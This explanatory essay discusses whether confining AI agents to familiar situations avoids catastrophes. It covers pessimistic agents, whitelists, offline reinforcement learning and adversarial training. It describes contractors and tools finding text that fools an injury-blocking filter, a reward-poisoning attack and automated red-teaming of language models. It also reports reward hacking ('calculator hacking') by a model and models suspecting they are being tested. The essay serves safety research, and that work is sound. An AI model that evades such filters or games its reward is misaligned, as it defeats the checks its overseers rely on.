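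A cautious agent also misses opportunities. In the example with four world models, raising β from 0.85 to 0.95 makes the robot take the slow route. If the probabilities are right, this lowers its average return from 0.77 to 0.59, and in seven cases out of ten the caution has no benefit because nobody cares about the vase.

The mentor's abilities also limit the agent, but the agent can sometimes do better than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 point and the other half a point, and so averages 0.75 points. They prove that the agent will choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They also expect, but do not prove, that a 99% pessimistic agent would often outperform people, because people overlook many patterns that their own observations make at least 99% certain.

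In these cases, the agent does better by choosing well among actions the mentor sometimes takes. T-REX, by contrast, could improve on its best example by extending a trend, such as fewer spills, to behaviour nobody had shown it. Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, the probability that their agent ever does something the mentor would never do approaches zero, provided a program can recognise such actions within the limits. If nobody in the household would ever carry two cups at once, a sufficiently pessimistic tea robot will keep making two trips.

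## Does keeping to familiar situations remove the need to foresee every catastrophe?

A tea robot that always makes two trips will never drop a second cup, and it needs no rule about second cups. The hope is that the same caution works against catastrophes in general, so that nobody has to list them. It rests on four premises:

1. Every catastrophe lies outside the familiar region, or the labels mark it as a catastrophe inside the region.
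2. The agent can tell where the region ends.
3. The agent can stay inside the region and away from the catastrophes marked there.
4. The useful work fits inside the region.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. The agent never leaves the region, so it causes none of the catastrophes outside. Every catastrophe inside the region is marked, and the agent avoids those. It also gets its work done, and nobody has to describe anything outside the region.

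Real premises hold only most of the time. For one delivery, let a be the chance that the robot meets an unmarked catastrophe inside the region, and b the chance that it mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one. Let c be the chance that it leaves the region, or runs into a marked catastrophe, despite knowing where the danger is. Then

chance of catastrophe ≤ a + b + c

If each of these is one in 10,000 and deliveries are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 deliveries could be as high as 26%.

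A narrower region is less likely to contain an unmarked catastrophe, but it leaves less room for useful work.

### Forgetting something on the list

If someone lists the dangers a robot must avoid and forgets one, nothing stops the robot from causing it. Omissions from a list of permitted situations are much less harmful, as long as stopping is safe, because they only make the robot stop or ask unnecessarily.

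In *Worrying about the Vase*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2018) built a safeguard on this difference. The agent assigns probabilities to what each object around it might be. It is penalized for any action that shifts these probabilities, in proportion to the shift, unless the change is on a whitelist learned from examples of acceptable changes. If an object goes from 95% likely to be a vase to 95% likely to be shards, 0.9 of the probability has moved, and the agent is penalized even though no one mentioned vases. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds that rewarded only reaching a goal quickly, an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. The agent with the whitelist completed every level without a side effect, at reasonable levels of sensor noise.

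In a comment on Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, Rohin Shah says it is an underrated point that, in some sense, avoiding the worst outcomes only requires people to "make sure AI systems don't do crazy high-impact things in new situations". He adds that uncertainty alone does not produce this caution. Suppose an agent encounters an unfamiliar kind of floor and assigns equal probability to a step on it being worth +10 or −10. The average is zero, so an agent that maximises average reward will cross the floor if that saves any time. To be cautious, it has to give extra weight to the bad case. Shah also doubts that such caution can rule out every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful.

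### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Some experiments show how much agents can learn from the examples alone, without correct rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra, Kolobov and Cheng trained about 16,000 agents on fixed sets of recordings, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards. Some of the wrong rewards were zero at every step, others were random numbers between 0 and 1, and others were the true reward with its sign reversed. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. On some sets of recordings, agents trained with these wrong rewards hopped better and stayed upright longer than the policy that had produced the recordings. In a few cases they also beat agents trained on the true reward.

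The explanation lies in where the recordings stop. Suppose the watchers take the cup away as soon as the tea robot tips it, so every recording of a spill ends there. Suppose also that somebody has reversed the labels, so tipping the cup earns +1 and walking carefully earns −0.5 per step. The worst possible reward is −1 per step, and γ is 0.9. A pessimistic algorithm has no data on what follows a tipped cup, so it assumes the worst from then on:

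tip the cup: 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8
keep walking: −0.5 × 10 = −5

The robot keeps the cup level even though spilling is labelled as good. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the labelled return *without ever leaving the recorded states and actions*, even though nobody gave it that constraint. Their proof covers MOReL, the planner with a halt state. When every way of staying within the recorded states and actions is also a good way of doing the task, the labels hardly matter.

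Keeping to familiar situations is different from copying the recorded actions. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, the recordings stopped early whenever the agent touched lava. A policy that copied the recorded actions failed, because an action can be common in the data and still lead to situations outside the data a few steps later. The pessimistic agent planned ahead and reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward.

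The effect disappears when the recordings do not favour good behaviour. All the recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, last 1,000 steps however badly it runs, so bad runs are as easy to continue as good ones. There, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying. Agents with wrong rewards also generally fell behind agents with the true reward when the recordings came from a mixture of policies, since a varied set offers more ways of surviving, including poor ones. Broad coverage helps an agent with the right reward, but it also gives an agent with a wrong reward more ways to behave badly, and the bounds on learning a reward do not reflect this drawback.

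According to one of their theorems, if the recordings cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, the trained agent will with high probability visit only safe states, whatever the labels are. The policy that made the recordings can be unsafe, because an engineer can delete the unsafe parts afterwards. The researchers tried this on a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, removing every step with a nonzero safety cost and training two ordinary algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised method for each task, and the agents generally incurred little safety cost, except on tasks that involved circling. The researchers call these results preliminary. The test supports the premise that an agent can stay inside a region. But because the benchmark's designers had already defined what counted as unsafe, it gives no evidence that people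 can clear a region of dangers they have not thought of.

Agents that learn to keep to familiar situations can do without recordings of disasters. This matters in medicine, where it would be wrong to harm patients to collect examples. But relabelling cannot easily correct a bad habit in the recordings. If everyone in a household carries tea over the baby's cot, a robot that stays close to their example will do the same, even if they later label this as poor performance.

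Later researchers have treated the effect mainly as a problem for testing reward learning. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a check that trains agents on the same three kinds of wrong reward and counts a set of recordings as unsuitable if the agents still do well. For the same reason, the experiments in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mostly avoid D4RL, the benchmark that includes the hopping robot. The effect also varies between algorithms. In simulated emergency braking for pedestrians, *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) reports that labels of zero barely affected one algorithm but significantly affected two others, whose errors can compound over time. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack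 against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards deliberately chosen to favour the poor behaviour in a set of recordings do mislead such agents.

### Reading danger from people's care

Assuming that labels mark every catastrophe inside the region seems to require a list of catastrophes again. Somebody has to notice that carrying a full cup past a child is dangerous before they can mark it. But people usually do notice, and so they slow down, use both hands and keep their distance, even if they would never think to write the danger down.

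Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, used this to infer how bad an accident would be from recordings in which it never happens. They tested it on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side and a goal at the end of the cliff. A walker chooses a direction and a level of care, c. It moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c) and otherwise in a random direction, and each extra level of care adds a fixed penalty.

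A single step beside the cliff shows why the level of care is informative. Suppose a random move goes over the edge a quarter of the time, each level of care costs 1 point and a fall costs D points. The average loss is

c + (1/4) × 2^(−c) × D

Raising care from c − 1 to c loses 1 point and saves D/4 × 2^(−c), so level c is best when D is between 4 × 2^c and 8 × 2^c. A walker who chooses level 3 thinks a fall would lose between 32 and 64 points, while one who chooses level 8 thinks it would lose between 1,024 and 2,048. A detour round the dog showed only that treading on it is worse than the detour.

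Hanslope and Aitchison first ran a standard maximum-entropy method on 10,000 walks without levels of care. It found the cliff and the goal but massively underestimated the penalty for falling. With 14 levels of care, 100 walks by a computer that knew the best policy were enough to show how severe the penalty was. One of the researchers then played ten games, holding a key down for longer to take more care. The inferred rewards varied a good deal between squares, but they again clearly showed that the cliff was disastrous.

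The standard method not only left out care but also used a different algorithm and a world in which moves never went astray. For the computer's walks, the care-based method also capped rewards at 1,000 and favoured large differences between actions, so the cap may have affected the size of the penalty it found. The players stated their care explicitly. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that a robot might infer care from a person's speed, but someone may walk slowly past the baby because they are tired.

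Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, infer care from distance instead. One person moved objects around other objects on a table in seven videos of 30 seconds to two minutes, all of them safe. For a pair of objects at distance d, the method computes

safety score = (share of the time the person kept them closer than d) × (prior chance that the pair is safe together)

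Suppose the person held a cup of water within 20 centimetres of a laptop 5% of the time, and within 50 centimetres 90% of the time. Multiplying these frequencies by a prior of 0.4 gives a score of 0.02 at 20 centimetres and 0.36 at 50, so a planner will keep the cup well away from the laptop. In practice the researchers relax the prior as the distance grows, because the plain product makes the robot too cautious.

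Calculating the probability in full would also require recordings of unsafe behaviour. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that, leaving aside tasks and safety, the distance between two objects does not depend on what they are. The prior comes from a language model's ratings of how risky each pair of objects is, and it largely determines the probability for pairs that the videos do not include. The method therefore relies on the foresight of the many people whose writing was used to train the language model.

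Neither method can reveal a danger that nobody recognises. A person who does not know that two cleaning fluids give off chlorine when mixed will pour them together without hesitation. People are also careful with things that are merely expensive, so a robot may learn to avoid a white carpet as strongly as a fall downstairs.

### Dangers that look familiar

In the first regression example, the robot's log contained only cups, spills and minutes. A run logged as (3, 0, 4) that also breaks a vase has the same record as the best-scoring attempt. The hull rule allows it, a set of reward models trained on these records will agree on its score, and no detector that uses the same record can flag it. Two premises fail here, because the region contains an unmarked catastrophe and the agent cannot tell that anything is new.

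Recording more, for instance with a camera, helps if whatever processes the images keeps information about the vase, but each added measurement also makes fewer situations count as close to the examples. The guarantees for asking a mentor show how quickly this drawback grows as measurements are added. The whitelist has the same weakness as the log. TurnTrout points out that it would apply no penalty to an agent that passed a strong magnet over a hard drive, since the drive still looks like a drive. Harm that happens slowly enough can be mistaken for sensor noise. And if the agent comes to classify a tiled floor as many separate tiles, it may pull the floor up without detecting that the floor is gone.

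Familiar steps can also add up to an unfamiliar result. Suppose the robot brings someone a gram of paracetamol with their tea, as it did in several approved recordings. Each delivery resembles those recordings, but eight in one day come to 8 grams, twice the usual daily limit for an adult. If the robot's state includes the day's total, the fifth delivery is clearly unfamiliar, but somebody must have realised that the total mattered. Comparing whole days instead of single deliveries avoids that problem, but the examples can cover very few of the ways a day can go.

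Familiar situations can include ones that lead to catastrophe but were scored well because the harm came later. For example, the watchers score a delivery when the cup reaches the table, before the cloth left beside the hob has caught fire. If they waited a day before scoring, they would know about the fire but not about a slow leak behind the wall, and the robot would learn more slowly.

Large numbers of robots can cause harm that no single robot could. A kettle draws about 3 kilowatts, so a million robots each boiling one at seven in the morning would use 3 gigawatts, about the output of three nuclear reactors. Each robot would be doing a familiar task in a familiar kitchen. Their makers can treat the fleet as one agent and include its total demand in the state, but no household's recordings contain that total.

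Using many robots also makes rare accidents in familiar situations more likely to show up. If a familiar delivery has a one-in-a-million chance of scalding someone, a single household will probably never see it happen, but a million robots that each make ten deliveries a day will scald about ten people daily. By the 3/n rule, even three million test deliveries without a scalding would only just rule out a rate that high.

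### When the world moves

The agent can end up outside the familiar region without doing anything new, because the world can change around it. When the baby learns to crawl, for example, a distance measure that compares only positions will not detect the change. New labels can correct this if someone provides them before the first accident.

Other changes are obvious, but the agent cannot avoid them. If a child runs in from the garden while the robot is carrying a full cup, the robot is in an unfamiliar situation however carefully it planned. The premise that it can stay inside the region is then false, so safety depends on the fallback. In a fire, the useful action is one that no approved delivery includes, so the premise that useful work fits inside the region also fails.

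Despite these cases, the argument still holds for some jobs. A robot on a fenced factory line meets few of them because its owners control what enters. The fence helps make the argument's premises true, and its builders can put it up without foreseeing every accident it prevents.

### Disasters among the examples

Examples of poor performance teach an agent what to avoid, but they also change which situations count as familiar. Suppose the watchers score the vase shortcut at −39, as in the earlier example. The shortcut is then one of the labelled attempts, so it lies inside the hull, and only the learned reward keeps the robot away from it.

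That protection depends on how accurately the label reflects the damage. With a penalty of 50 for a broken vase, a version of the shortcut that breaks it one time in 20 scores 11 − 2.5 = 8.5, so the robot prefers the slow route, which scores 10. If the watchers' scale stops at 0, the penalty is only 11, and the same version of the shortcut scores 11 − 0.55 = 10.45. The robot will then take it unless a detector rejects the route. The hull rule would have excluded this version before anyone labelled a broken vase.

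The system should therefore not treat a situation as approved just because it resembles an example. An engineer can define the familiar region from approved attempts alone and use the failures only to learn the reward. Another option is to cut each recording of a failure just before the harm, as the hopping robot's recordings stop at a fall, so that a pessimistic planner treats everything beyond that point as unknown. Both options require someone to recognise the harm in a recording, which is much easier than predicting it.

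### Searching for catastrophes instead

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) relies on this kind of recognition and does not confine the agent to familiar situations. During training, a judge can say whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic, as when a self-driving car accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The records can be invented, so training can start before the agent has acted in the real world. Once the agent is in use, it cannot consult the judge, and one catastrophic record counts as complete failure.

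With unlimited calls to the judge, a training program can run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. If the judge finds a catastrophe in any of the resulting records, the program adds that record to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. Christiano notes that this process must end if the agent learns competently. The number of catastrophes found is at most the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

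Checking the agent in "every possible environment" is impractical. If the agent can observe any of ten things at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. Christiano proposes replacing the search with an adversary, a second learning system that acts as the agent's environment. It earns +1 when the agent's record is catastrophic and −1 when it is not. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent goes on to a real episode. Christiano says this approach has serious problems and does not expect it to work alone. He later illustrated one of them with an adversary that needs 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. It would take 34 years to find the thirtieth, and the agent could encounter that failure in the real world long before then.

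The model also assumes that some policy is never catastrophic, whatever the world does. Shah objected in a comment that this is a strong assumption, because if the world can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, the disaster happens in some world regardless of the agent's actions. Either the world must have limits or the judge must consider whether the agent decided badly. Christiano's description points towards both, since a record should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. That makes the judge's work harder. A very capable system could take a disastrous action that looks harmless to a person, so for such systems Christiano wants a judge made up of people and AI who are together more competent than the agent.

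*Online Learning 2* also studies learning with catastrophes. It gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid them, but describes these conditions as hard to meet. Some hypothesis about where the catastrophes lie must be roughly right, the engineers must know what inputs to expect, and training must be separate from use so that mistakes in training do no harm.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried the adversarial approach at Redwood Research. A language model continued short stories, and a second network, the filter, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Injury stood in for catastrophe because ordinary people can recognise it. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the filter failed to block, a language model paraphrased these, and contractors then wrote more with a tool that suggested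 words likely to fool the filter. The researchers retrained the filter after each kind of attack.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Failures took about twice as long to find and were generally less blatant, but they did not disappear. The last row of the table shows a limit of testing on familiar data. The ordinary test used the same kind of stories as the first training set, and it showed no difference between a filter that people could fool in 20 minutes and one that took them 44. The filter blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories. The language model could write another continuation, but a robot that rejects a quarter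 of its safe movements may not have an alternative ready.

Automated adversaries have since become better at finding rare behaviour. Skapars and Manino (2026) note in *BLOOM-WILT* that users of a deployed language model routinely see behaviour that never appeared in testing, because they have orders of magnitude more conversations with it than any test includes. Their program revises its approach to the model after each round. It also makes rare replies more likely by mixing the model's usual next-word probabilities with those it gives when told to show the behaviour. The program found more of the behaviour than the method it built on in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour.

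### Checking the familiar region

A search can also test the premise that the familiar region contains no unmarked catastrophes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in general, not only catastrophes. They took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to look for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, and far less often than in ordinary evaluations.

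Williams and colleagues say coverage under this method depends mostly on replaying enough conversations and auditing them sensitively enough. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Predicted frequencies were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst error for one release, GPT-5.4, was for a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

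Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real system, such as tools that responded differently. With a perfect replay, using older conversations would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. This is somewhat reassuring about the effect of changes in the world, but it covers only common requests over a few months. The researchers' threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%. Misbehaviour just below that rate could still happen nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations, and even one case would be too many if it were catastrophic.

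Confinement and search can make up for each other's weaknesses. Search can find unmarked catastrophes inside the familiar region, which a detector of unfamiliar situations does not flag, and confinement leaves fewer sequences to search. Suppose only three of the ten possible observations are familiar at each of the 20 steps, and the agent stops safely at any other. The adversary then has 3²⁰ sequences to try, about 3.5 billion, instead of 10²⁰, and the computer that needed 3,000 years would finish in four seconds. The adversary must also attack the detector, since a single unfamiliar observation that passes for a familiar one lets the agent leave the region.

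### What people still have to foresee

Keeping to familiar situations removes the need to list bad outcomes. Nobody has to write down that the robot might scald a child, a guest or the dog, short-circuit the toaster or stain a borrowed book. If the robot records where hot liquid is and what the liquid could reach, stopping whenever that combination is new prevents all of these accidents.

Keeping to familiar situations still requires people to supply examples that cover the work, a way to detect situations the examples don't cover, and a measure of similarity that rates situations as close only if they are about equally dangerous. Most of the remaining foresight goes into the measure, because its designers must choose which facts about the world the robot compares. There are far fewer facts than outcomes to consider, since ten yes-or-no facts already distinguish 1,024 situations. But omitting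 a fact does more harm than omitting one entry from a list of dangers, because it can hide every danger that depends on that fact. If the designers forget to record whether the baby can crawl, the robot will treat situations that are dangerous only for a crawling baby as ordinary ones.
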